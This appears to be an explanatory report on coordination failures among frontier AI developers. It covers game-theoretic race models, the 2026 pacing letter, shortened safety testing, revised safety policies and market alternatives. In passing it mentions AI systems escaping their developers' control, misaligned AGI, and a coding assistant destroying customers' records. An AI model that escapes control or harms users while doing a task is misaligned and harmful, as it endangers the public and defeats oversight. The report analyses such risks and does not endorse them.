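# Coordination failures in competitive AI development, and whether democratic institutions can correct them

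## What a coordination failure is, and why AI development may be one

A small number of companies, most of them American or Chinese, are developing artificial intelligence (AI) systems that are among the most capable yet built. Policy writers call these companies frontier developers. They compete for customers, researchers, computing hardware and investment, and the American and Chinese governments each worry about falling behind the other. In 2026 many of the people who run these companies said publicly that the work was moving too fast and that competition kept them from slowing it. If they are right, the industry is producing a result that its members do not want, which social scientists call a coordination failure. Social scientists have a fairly well developed account of when such failures arise and what can end them.

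*Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 open letter signed by more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers, states the problem briefly. The signatories warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They wrote that each company and country was "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing, rather than a halt. Pacing means holding the growth of AI capabilities to a rate that safety work can match.

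The names included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and the chief executive of Anthropic, Dario Amodei. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic also backed the idea as companies, while Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately respond. In September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), saying that developers must slow down. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed his essay within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). If these people control the pace of development and agree that it should be slower, why would they need anyone's help to slow down?

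### The basic terms

A coordination failure is an outcome that every party likes less than another they could have reached by acting together. Some of these failures are harder to correct than others. *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* (de Neufville 2021), which summarizes a review by de Neufville and Seth Baum, separates cases where the parties' interests mostly align, such as choosing a common technical platform, from competitive cases such as races, where a party can gain by acting against the group's interest. When each party gains by not doing its share, whatever the others do, the failure is a collective action problem.

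An externality is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on people who had no part in the decision. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives the example of Volkswagen, which recalled over 8,000 vehicles in 2018 because of a possible brake fault. The fault endangered pedestrians and other drivers as well as the people inside, who had chosen the car. Askell and colleagues expect companies to spend too little on preventing harm to outsiders because companies don't bear the full cost of that harm.

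A public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that nobody can be stopped from using. A lower risk of an AI catastrophe fits this definition. A developer that spends six months making its systems safer pays for all of that work, but its rivals and everyone else also benefit from the lower risk. A company can charge for safety that matters only to the buyer of its product, which is one reason to expect markets to supply that kind of safety much better than the kind that protects everyone.

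First-mover advantage is the lasting extra reward for developing or deploying a technology first. It can come from patents and trade secrets, from customers who find it hard to switch, or from an early claim on scarce hardware, data and talent. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that AI may offer no such advantage, since a latecomer can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and they describe their paper as an analysis of the more pessimistic scenarios. They also point out that an AI race may have no end, so companies might keep competing to stay ahead of one another and remain under pressure to hurry.

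### Two firms, two choices

Suppose two developers, A and B, each decide whether to be careful or to race. The numbers represent how well each firm does by its own standards, counting profit, reputation and its own exposure to an accident.

| | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | A gets 6, B gets 6 | A gets 1, B gets 8 |
| A races | A gets 8, B gets 1 | A gets 3, B gets 3 |

If B is careful, A gets 6 by being careful and 8 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by being careful and 3 by racing. A does better by racing in both cases, and since B faces the same payoffs, B races too. Each ends up with 3, when each could have had 6 if both had been careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

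Trust does not help the two firms here. Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B being careful. A then expects a payoff of 6*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 5*p*, from care, and 8*p* + 3(1 − *p*), or 3 + 5*p*, from racing. Racing is better by 2 whatever the value of *p*, so A does better by breaking its promise to be careful even if it is certain that B will keep the same promise.

The game changes if the lone racer gets 5 instead of 8, perhaps because customers avoid a product that skipped its safety tests, or because the rival catches up before the lead is worth much. A now prefers to be careful if B is careful, 6 against 5, but still prefers to race if B races, 3 against 1. The two stable outcomes, where neither firm gains by changing course alone, are both firms being careful and both racing. This is an assurance game, also called a stag hunt after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a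 deer only if all of them stay at their posts.

In the assurance game, A expects 1 + 5*p* from care and 3 + 2*p* from racing, so care is the better choice once *p* passes two-thirds. Anything that makes each firm confident enough that the other will take care is sufficient, such as a public commitment or an inspector with access to both. Once both firms take care, neither gains by switching to racing, so no enforcement is needed. In the prisoner's dilemma, no amount of confidence is enough, and somebody has to change the payoffs. A penalty of 3 on racing would reduce the lone racer's payoff from 8 to 5 and the payoff from mutual racing from 3 to 0, making care the better choice whatever the other firm does.

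Askell and colleagues list five factors that make cooperation between AI companies more likely, and these closely match the parts of the example. One is high trust, which corresponds to *p*. The other four concern the payoffs: a large shared gain from cooperating (the 6), a limited loss for a firm that cooperates alone (the 1), a limited gain from exploiting a careful rival (the 8) and a large shared loss if nobody cooperates (the 3). Small changes in these payoffs can have a large effect. If the lone careful firm in the assurance game gets 2 instead of 1, the confidence it needs to choose care falls from two-thirds to one-half.

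The table includes only the two firms. Suppose mutual racing gave each firm a payoff of 7. Neither would then regret the race, so there would be no coordination failure between them, and any harm to the public would be an externality that more trust between the firms could not fix. Calling AI development a coordination failure among developers is therefore a claim about what the developers themselves prefer, and it could be false. The example also has only two players and one round, a simplification that formal models of AI races relax.

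### What the developers' words can show

Axios, in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), put the industry in the harder category, and some signatories of the July letter would agree. Shantanu Jain of OpenAI wrote, in a comment quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter*, that the default interest of each company and country is to "push the accelerator all the way down", even if humanity would be better off otherwise. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, gave a reason for signing that fits the assurance game better. He said *Pacing the Frontier* would help establish common knowledge of a possible need for coordination, meaning that everyone knows about it and knows that the others do too. Such knowledge helps much more when parties will cooperate if others do than when they will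 race regardless. Schulman also hoped that companies would voluntarily start designing coordination mechanisms.

Public statements are weak evidence on this point. In both versions of the example, a firm does better when its rival is careful, whatever the firm itself intends to do, so a developer with no plan to slow down still has a reason to call for everyone to slow down. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, had a similar suspicion when he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for government. If they did not, he wrote in a post that Berkowitz quotes, the public would know that the call was "just another bid for regulatory capture", that is, an attempt to make the regulator serve the industry. Failing this test would prove less than he suggests, because even a sincere firm in a prisoner's dilemma would decline to slow down alone, and that is the situation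 the signatories describe.

There is little evidence of what each developer would accept if all its rivals had to accept it too. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, favours a slower pace but calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Amodei should say whether he would want a pause that included all relevant parties, because objecting to stopping alone is quite different from objecting to stopping at all. The employees also disagree among themselves. Danny Sawyer of Google signed because he thinks a planned approach is better than a panicked one, although he also thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. All these people want to be able to slow down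 together, but that shared preference is fairly narrow. Several chief executives also say they want to do so now. This is enough to make a coordination failure plausible, but it doesn't show how much slower a pace the developers would choose jointly.

### Small groups and large ones

The number of parties, as well as their payoffs, affects whether they cooperate. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that people with a common interest will often fail to act on it. In a large group, one member's contribution makes no noticeable difference, and all members enjoy the result whether or not they contributed, so most leave the work to others unless someone compels them to help or offers them a private reward. In a small group, each member has more at stake and can see who is shirking. One member may even gain enough to do all the work alone.

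A small group whose members each have a lot at stake will usually organise more easily than a large group whose members each have little at stake, even when the large group has more to lose in total. For example, a safety rule might cost five companies $1 billion each and save 300 million people $100 each. The public would gain $30 billion, six times what the companies would lose. But each company would have good reason to spend millions opposing the rule, while few citizens would have reason to spend more than an afternoon supporting it.

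Because there are few frontier AI developers, they have a better chance than firms in most industries of agreeing on restraint and noticing when one of them breaks the agreement. The same advantage can help them resist rules that would protect everyone else. Olson also saw a special difficulty for competitors in a market. Firms that restrict output to raise prices need almost every rival to join them, because a firm that stays out profits from the others' restraint. An agreement to limit the pace of AI development would have the same weakness, since one developer outside it could take the lead that the others had given up. How serious this weakness is depends on how many developers there are and how closely matched they are.

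### Who the frontier developers are

There is no official list, and the answer depends on the cutoff one chooses. The table below uses two measures. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, combines tests of coding, science, knowledge and office work into a single index. Arena, a website, asks users to vote between anonymous answers and converts the votes into chess-style ratings.

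| Developer | Country | Recent model | Standing in October and November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | Claude Fable 5.2 | First on the index, at 65 |
| OpenAI | United States | GPT-6.2 Astra | Second on the index, at about 62 |
| Google | United States | Gemini 4 Carbon | 60 on the index; first in Arena's overall vote, at 1,527 |
| Meta | United States | Muse Wonder | Fourth in Arena's overall vote, at 1,512 |
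| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | United States | Grok 4.7 | 29th in Arena's vote on web-page coding, at 1,639 |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen4 Max | Ninth in Arena's vote on web-page coding, at 1,752 |
| Moonshot | China | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 46 on the index; 27th in Arena's overall vote, at 1,483 |
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 22nd in Arena's vote on web-page coding, at 1,659 |

The index scores come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) and the October edition of its index (2026), except Anthropic's 65, which comes from PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. The Arena ratings come from *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly ranking by the Chinese technology site IT之家, which cautions that votes reflect what users like and do not measure absolute ability.

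The gaps between the leading models are small. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a score of 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164 on the capabilities index kept by the research institute Epoch AI. Epoch AI calculates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so two points amount to less than two months of progress. Users notice even less of a difference. In March 2026, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* put Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI within 25 points of one another on Arena, which ranks models by user votes. By late November, Google's first-placed model led Moonshot's best by 39 points, which under the usual chess rating formula means voters would prefer Google's model about 56 times in 100.

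The Chinese developers are further behind on capability tests than in the votes. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months, though the current gap may be different. Epoch AI also estimates that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed models by about four months since January 2026. But when Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index in October, with more of the test questions kept private, closed models' lead over open ones grew from 3 points to 12. Part of that increase must come from the new tests, and it suggests that the trailing models may be further behind than the older scores indicated.

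Short leads have two opposing effects in the two-firm example. If rivals catch up in a few months, the lone racer gains less, which moves its payoff from 8 towards 5 and makes trust more useful. But the lone careful firm also loses its place quickly, which keeps its payoff of 1 low. On 27 October Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led the index with 58. Three weeks later it stood at 59, and new models from OpenAI and Google had both passed it. Anthropic kept the lead only because it had also released a stronger model. None of these companies broke its word, since pacing as Amodei defines it does not mean halting model training. Still, three weeks gives a company very little time to be careful on its own before the market notices.

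### Four proposed answers

De Neufville groups the remedies for collective action problems into private markets, self-organisation and government regulation, and considers none of them sufficient for every case. In the debate over AI, some proposals would have government pass laws that bind many competing developers, while others would have it replace the competition with a state programme.

Defenders of market discipline hold that property rights, customers, insurers and courts can make carelessness unprofitable. They would count it a success if developers paid for the harm they caused and safety improved without any authority setting the pace. Supporters of agreement among rivals want developers to set common limits and let outsiders check them. For them, success would mean that developers kept to the limits even when breaking them would put one ahead. Advocates of democratic law want legislatures,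 agencies and courts to bind every developer alike, and they would judge the rules by whether they came in time, worked, and could still be corrected by the public. Supporters of a centralised state programme would place the main projects under one public authority. They would consider it successful if the most advanced AI developed no faster than that authority could make it safe, and no domestic rival remained to pressure the authority to move faster.

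## Why competition might make AI development less safe

Three of these four answers assume that competition makes developers less careful. Defenders of market discipline have more doubts, since competition improves most products and careless firms lose customers. Part of the disagreement is technical. Since 2013, economists and other researchers have built several mathematical models of an AI race and worked out what self-interested players would do in each. A model can show what would have to be true for competition to be dangerous, and outsiders can then check some of those conditions, but the model can't establish that real companies behave as its players do.

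### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the earliest of these models. In it, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum *µ*, then chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works as intended.

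A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, where *e* stands for enmity. If enmity is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if it is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The maximum *µ* determines how much skill matters compared with recklessness. If *µ* is 10, the teams differ widely in ability, so dropping every precaution, which adds only 1 to a team's score, will seldom change who wins. If *µ* is 0.5, a team can nearly always win by being reckless enough.

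Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same safety level *s*, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning rather than losing is worth *se* to the team, because the winner's AI works with probability *s* and the team loses *e* if a working AI belongs to someone else. The team therefore gains *εse*/*µ* from the better chance of winning, but it also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster if it wins, for an expected loss of *ε*/*n*. The gain and the loss are equal when *s* = *µ*/(*en*), so the probability of disaster is 1 − *µ*/(*en*). When *µ* is at least *en*, every team chooses complete safety.

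With *µ* at 2 and enmity at 1, two teams are perfectly safe. Three teams have a 33% chance of disaster and five teams have a 60% chance. Halving the enmity among the five teams cuts their risk to 20%.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster, again with *µ* at 2 and enmity at 1:

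| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge of capabilities makes the race more dangerous because teams can better judge when a risk is worth taking. A team that knows it is weak can compensate by taking more risks. When all capabilities are public, the strongest team always wins, and its safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by the enmity between teams, up to a maximum of 1. At full enmity, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3, because any more caution would make it worthwhile for the second team to cut its own precautions and overtake.

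Adding teams usually raises the risk, but not always. If each team knows only its own capability and *µ* is 10, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 1.3% to 0.5%. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and the strongest of five teams is less likely to be weak than the stronger of two.

In this model, the harmful knowledge is about capability. Teams cannot observe or guarantee one another's precautions, so the model does not show what would happen if they could. The result about information therefore does not necessarily count against proposals to open AI companies to outside reviewers.

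The model's weakest assumption is that the contest ends when one developer finishes. Today's leading developers release AI systems in turn and overtake one another within weeks. A developer that loses one round can try again, so it has less reason to risk everything on winning that round. But repeated rounds would also expose the public to every developer's mistakes, whereas in the model only the winner's precautions matter.

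### More firms and fewer precautions

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that have a limited budget instead of a randomly drawn level of capability. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means an AI system that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides its budget between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely but delays AGI's arrival. In the model, when the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

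The paper also identifies a critical market size, below which a firm can expect to benefit from achieving AGI. Above that size, firms keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in an account of the work by the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a firm that leaves the race would suffer from a catastrophe anyway, so it may as well stay in and hope to win.

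This would explain how executives can sincerely warn of disaster while investing billions in the same technology. It also bears on David Sacks's suspicion that developers who ask for rules are trying to capture the regulator. Bueno de Mesquita points out that a firm may want rules for the whole industry because they would relieve it of the pressure to sacrifice safety. Such a firm is still acting in its own interest, but the rules could also protect the public.

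In this model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but the effect on the risk of catastrophe reverses once the number of firms passes a critical level. With few competitors, extra resources may make development safer because firms can spend them on precautions as well as speed. Limits on computing power could therefore increase the risk in an industry with few firms, although they might reduce it in one with many.

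The Chicago model relies heavily on the assumption that safety spending does nothing to help a firm win, which is often false for ordinary faults. A company whose coding assistant deletes its customers' files will lose those customers. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on insuring frontier AI, argues that safety spending is hard to separate from spending on product quality, and that fierce competition should lead companies to invest considerably in preventing many types of accident. It also argues that frontier developers neglect research into rare, catastrophic risks. The Chicago model fits those risks much better than it fits ordinary product faults, because customers can't easily reward a company for preventing a disaster.

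### When to release a product

A developer also has to decide when to release a finished system. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models this choice with two firms and two periods. Neither firm knows at the start whether its system is safe. Each can release its system in the first period, or spend that period testing it and decide in the second whether to release it. Release reveals with certainty whether a system is safe, and a firm whose system causes harm withdraws it after one period. Testing may miss a dangerous system but never flags a safe one as dangerous.

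A firm that has the market to itself earns 1 per period from a safe system and pays a liability if the system is unsafe. When both firms release in the same period, each takes half the market and half of those gains and losses. If one firm releases a safe system early and the other follows, the early firm has a first-mover advantage and keeps more than half the market. The two systems may also share flaws because developers build them with similar methods, and the model includes a measure of how correlated their risks are.

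Suppose each system has a 55% chance of being unsafe, the liability for an unsafe system is 1, and testing catches every dangerous system. Immediate release then has an expected value of 0.45 − 0.55, or −0.10, in the first period. Testing would reveal just as much without the loss, so the firms would earn more in total if both waited. But suppose a firm that releases early keeps 80% of the market against a later rival, 30 points more than an equal share. If the systems have identical flaws, there is a 45% chance that both are safe and this advantage matters. The advantage is worth 0.45 × 0.3, or 0.135, which exceeds the expected loss of 0.10. Each firm therefore releases early whatever the other does, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

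If the two risks are independent, the chance that both systems are safe falls to about 20%, and the advantage is worth only about 0.06. A firm would not release early on its own, because it would bear the full expected loss of 0.10. But if it expects its rival to release early, it does so too, because it would share the market and bear a loss of only 0.05. It is a stable outcome for both firms to wait or for both to release early, but both firms prefer that they both wait. Choi and colleagues call the early releases a race to the bottom driven by the "fear of missing out". The situation is an assurance game, so a credible assurance that the rival will wait would be enough to prevent the race.

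The same model can produce the opposite problem. Suppose the systems have identical flaws, each has a 62% chance of being unsafe, testing catches only three dangerous systems in four, and an early firm keeps 60% of the market. A firm's expected profit now depends on the two decisions as follows:

| | Rival releases early | Rival waits |
|---|---|---|
| Firm releases early | 0.07 | −0.01 |
| Firm waits | 0.15 | 0.05 |

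Each firm does better by waiting, whatever the other does. Each wants the other to release early so that it can learn from the effects on the public, but neither does. The firms would earn more if both released early, but society may be better off with both waiting if a catastrophe would do great harm to outsiders.

As the chance that a system is unsafe rises, the model's outcome changes from a race to the bottom, to this excessive waiting, and then to no early release even if the firms coordinate. When the liability equals one period's profit and the two periods count equally, that last range begins at 73%. Competition can therefore speed up or delay a release, and the danger of a rush is greatest when first movers gain a lot and the product is risky but not extremely so.

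Even a firm with no rivals will release a system too early if it bears a smaller share of the harm the system causes than of the benefits, so removing competition would not solve that problem.

The assumption that an unsafe system can do only one period of harm is reasonable for a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, but not for a system that escapes its developer's control or helps somebody build a weapon, where withdrawal may come too late. The assumption also makes early release look more attractive as a way to learn, because the firm always survives releasing an unsafe system.

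### A disaster that nobody can avoid by waiting

Ordinarily, one would expect a larger potential disaster to make competitors more cautious. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that this expectation fails when the disaster would strike everyone equally. The players are two states, each deciding whether to deploy AGI first. The leader pays a cost *I*. With probability *π* the system is safe and produces a prize *V*, of which the follower receives a share *S*. With probability 1 − *π* both players suffer a loss *D*. Their expected payoffs are:

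- leader: (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*
- follower: *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*

The expected loss from disaster, (1 − *π*)*D*, appears in both lines, so it cancels out when a player compares the payoffs of the two roles. A player therefore prefers to lead whenever the prize, *V*, exceeds *I* / ((1 − 2*S*)*π*), no matter how terrible the disaster would be.

Suppose the prize is worth 100, the leader bears a cost of 10, deployment has an 80% chance of being safe, each player loses 1,000 in a disaster, and the follower wins nothing. The leader's expected payoff is 80 − 200 − 10, or −130, and the follower's is −200. Deploying first is better than following by 70, even though the leader expects a loss from deploying. If each player loses 2,000 in a disaster instead, the payoffs fall to −330 and −400, and the gap is still 70.

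Tan calls the range of prizes for which players deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region". In this example, a player prefers leading to following once the prize exceeds 12.5, but leading has a positive expected payoff only once the prize exceeds 262.5. Doubling the loss from a disaster raises the second threshold to 512.5 but does not change the first, so the region widens as the potential disaster gets worse.

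Confidence in one's own precautions strengthens the incentive to race. If a player believes that its system has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%, finishing first seems to reduce everyone's risk. This adds 100 to the value of leading if a disaster would mean a loss of 1,000, and 200 if the loss would be 2,000. The players most afraid of AI could then have the strongest reason to hurry. Tan finds this kind of reasoning in Amodei, Musk and Altman's public justifications for building advanced AI.

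The result depends heavily on what a player thinks will happen if it waits. Tan compares leading with following, and a player can follow only if the other side deploys. Suppose instead that the other side also waits with probability *r*, and that both players get 0 if neither deploys. Waiting then has an expected payoff of −200(1 − *r*) in the first example, which beats −130 once *r* exceeds 35%. If the disaster causes a loss of 2,000, the threshold falls to 17.5%. The size of the disaster therefore matters again, and a worse one makes restraint easier.

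Tan acknowledges that Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the research organisation RAND reached a similar conclusion in 2025. In their model, mutual restraint becomes stable when the harm from misaligned AGI, meaning AGI whose goals conflict with human interests, exceeds the advantage of moving first. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) likewise finds that two firms will not race forever if the risk is high enough. Tan replies that the RAND model describes a choice made before the race begins, whereas the race is already under way and each player should take its rival's acceleration as given.

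Tan's bleak conclusion follows if each side is certain that the other will deploy, but not if each has reasonable doubts. Whether they are certain is an empirical question that the algebra cannot settle. Tan's prediction that a limited AI disaster, or "warning shot", would not slow the race by itself also depends on what each side expects. Such a disaster could matter a great deal if it led each side to expect more caution from the other.

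Tan also assumes that the winner takes nearly everything and gains lasting dominance over its rival. Such dominance is more plausible between states than between companies a few months apart. As the follower's share of the prize approaches half, the incentive to deploy first disappears.

### How much of the haste comes from rivalry

These models combine two reasons for developers to hurry. Developers want to beat their rivals to a prize, and they ignore much of the damage that their speed could do to others. As the two-firm example showed, an agreement among developers can remove the first reason without addressing harm to the public.

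Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure the two separately. In the paper, three labs each decide how much of their computing power to use to make models more capable. The race runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Going slower leaves more time for safety research, whose results protect all later models, but it also prolongs exposure to the models already in use. A catastrophe destroys every lab's stake, while arriving earlier improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize.

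In Gan's main scenario, racing labs finish in 18 months with a 75% risk of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximises the labs' own joint payoff, they take 69 months and the risk falls to about 4%. Removing the contest for the prize before the other reason for haste eliminates more than 90% of this difference in risk. That share depends on the order of removal because the two reasons amplify each other. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the difference, or 44% if the scenario starts from a 25% risk.

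These numbers rest on assumptions and are not forecasts. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumes that racing labs put half of their computing power into research. Gan then sets the strength of the contest at whatever level would make that choice rational. The contest therefore accounts for whatever part of the assumed speed the model's other motives cannot explain. If labs hurry for some other reason, such as overconfidence or a belief that AI will save lives, the calculation attributes that haste to rivalry. For takeoff periods shorter than about 13 months, no strength of contest reproduces the assumed behaviour.

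The comparison still helps show what kind of change would slow the labs. If every lab published its findings about capabilities immediately, none could get ahead, and all would choose the coordinated pace. Gan cautions that real open-source releases come late, leave some research private, and help foreign rivals. Slowing down one lab alone achieves much less than a common rule would, because the other labs slow only part of the way.

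In the 2013 model, and in those of Gan and of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, more competitors usually mean more danger. In Gan's model, each lab may race less hard if every additional lab brings its own separate hazard, but total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates. The agreement among the three models is weaker evidence than it seems, because they all assume a valuable prize for being first and a direct trade-off between speed and safety. Choi and colleagues, who let firms learn from a rival's mistakes, find that competition can also make firms wait.

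### What developers have actually done

Companies could resist these incentives, so the most direct test is whether developers have spent less time on safety checks as competition increased. In April 2025, the Financial Times article *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside testers only days to assess its latest models, down from several months in the past. Testers of GPT-4, released in 2023, had six months. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* also points to a growing number of stories about leading firms rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities.

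Accounts from people involved are good evidence that testing got faster. Given the pressure to release, it is reasonable to infer that rivalry was the cause, but this is still an inference, as is the claim that less testing time means less safety. OpenAI said it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly through automation, and a test that takes a week by hand may take an hour by machine. Automation is less reassuring when testers need time to discover a danger that nobody thought to look for.

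Departures of safety staff are harder to interpret. In May 2024, OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people, after both of the team's leaders resigned. Tan treats this as a sign that developers are cutting the "alignment tax", the time and computing power that safety work takes away from progress. Several researchers who left OpenAI that year complained that commercial deadlines were taking priority over safety. Their complaints are evidence that OpenAI put speed ahead of safety, but competition may not have been the reason. A company with no rivals could also set aggressive deadlines to earn revenue or keep promises to investors.

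The link to competition is clearer in written policies, which sometimes mention competition explicitly. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards a dangerous model requires. The new version allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, and would publicly acknowledge the adjustment.

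Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Earlier versions of the policy said that Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another frontier developer passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous level of capability without equivalent measures. The new condition, as Semafor describes it, depends on how close a rival is rather than on the rival's safeguards.

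Neither document proves that either company has released a less safe model as a result. A conditional promise can also be a sensible way to cooperate in an assurance game, and stating the condition openly may help rivals predict what the firm will do. But Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a credible commitment to caution can induce competitors to slow down too, and a promise that lapses when competitors are close has much less of that effect.

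How often Anthropic's new condition would let it keep going depends on what counts as a significant lead. In September 2026, the gap between OpenAI's and Anthropic's best models was less than two months. If that is too small to count, Anthropic would not have to pause in the kind of close race that is most dangerous in these models of competition.

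## The case that markets and property rights are the better safeguard

One can accept that competition rushes AI developers and still think that markets would control the danger better than any public authority. Competition lets customers switch to another developer, and a developer that harms people can lose sales, lawsuits and investors. An authority that took over these decisions might make worse ones, and its mistakes would affect everyone. Economists worked out most of this argument decades before frontier AI developers existed.

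### Prices, bargains and owners

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that much of the knowledge an economy needs is local and short-lived, such as which machine is standing idle or which ship has room for more cargo. The people who have this knowledge can't pass all of it to a planner, because the statistics that planners use lump together cases that differ in important ways. People can instead coordinate largely through prices. If a source of tin disappears, the price of tin rises, and thousands of manufacturers use less of it without needing to know why.

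Applied to AI, Hayek's argument is that a hospital knows better than a ministry which mistakes by a medical model would hurt its patients, and that hospitals can use this knowledge if they are free to choose among developers. Hayek was also wary of planning by an organised industry, which he equated with monopoly, so his argument counts against a pacing agreement among developers as well as against a state programme.

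Hayek conceded that a group of well-chosen experts might have the best command of scientific knowledge. Whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon is closer to a scientific question than to one about local conditions, and a customer is unlikely to know the answer. Prices also convey information only about things that people trade, such as tin, and a small increase in the chance of a catastrophe has no price.

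Ronald Coase's *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) deals with harms that have no price. In its main example, a rancher's cattle stray onto a neighbour's farm, where two steers destroy $3 worth of crops a year and three destroy $6. If the rancher has to pay for the damage, the third steer adds $3 in compensation. If the rancher owes nothing, the farmer will offer up to $3 to have the third steer removed, and a rancher who keeps it gives up that money. The third steer therefore costs the rancher $3 in both cases, so the herd ends up the same size whichever way the law decides who pays whom.

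This works only if bargaining is free, which Coase called very unrealistic. People have to find one another, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that everyone keeps to it. Coase thought government regulation might do better when a harm such as smoke affects many people, though he believed economists generally overestimated its advantages. *Understanding the Problem of Social Cost* notes that economists were most attracted to the first four sections of Coase's article, which take up seven and a half of its 44 pages and end before it introduces the costs of bargaining. Anyone who cites Coase to show that private bargains can deal with every harm is relying on those early pages.

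Harold Demsetz (1967), in *Toward a Theory of Property Rights*, argued that property rights develop when the gains from making people bear the effects of their own actions become larger than the expense of doing so. His example was the Montagnais, an Indigenous people of the region around Quebec. While they hunted mainly for food, anyone could hunt anywhere. The fur trade then made animals more valuable and hunting more intense, so each hunter's catch did more harm to the others. Families began to mark out territories, which gave them a reason to leave enough animals to breed. No such territories developed on the south-western plains, where the animals were worth less to traders and wandered too far to be kept on one family's land.

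The example is encouraging for defenders of markets because the rules adapted to a new problem without a central plan, but they adapted slowly. A missionary who spent the winter of 1633–34 with the Montagnais recorded no sign of private land, and an account from 1723 describes families marking their hunting grounds. Econlib's *Toward a Constitutional Theory of Property Rights* adds that Demsetz's theory takes for granted the institutions that property rights need before they can emerge. The harm from an AI catastrophe would also be more like the plains animals than the forest ones, because it would cross any boundary an owner could draw.

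### How carelessness could cost a developer money

Suppose a developer sells a coding assistant to 1,000 businesses, and each year the assistant destroys the records of 20 of them, costing each of those businesses $10 million. The developer could prevent this by spending $100 million a year. The average customer expects to lose $200,000 a year, so if customers understand the risk, each will pay up to that much more for a safe version. If the developer charges each customer an extra $150,000 a year, it takes in $150 million and keeps $50 million after paying for prevention. If it does nothing, a rival can offer the safer product and take its customers.

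Customers may not know that a product is faulty when they buy it, but they can learn from one another's accidents. Askell and colleagues explain that a company which expects to deal with the same customers and regulators for a long time should consider how accidents will affect its reputation, because a bad reputation will reduce its future sales. Some developers hope for a "race to the top", in which companies compete to be the safest.

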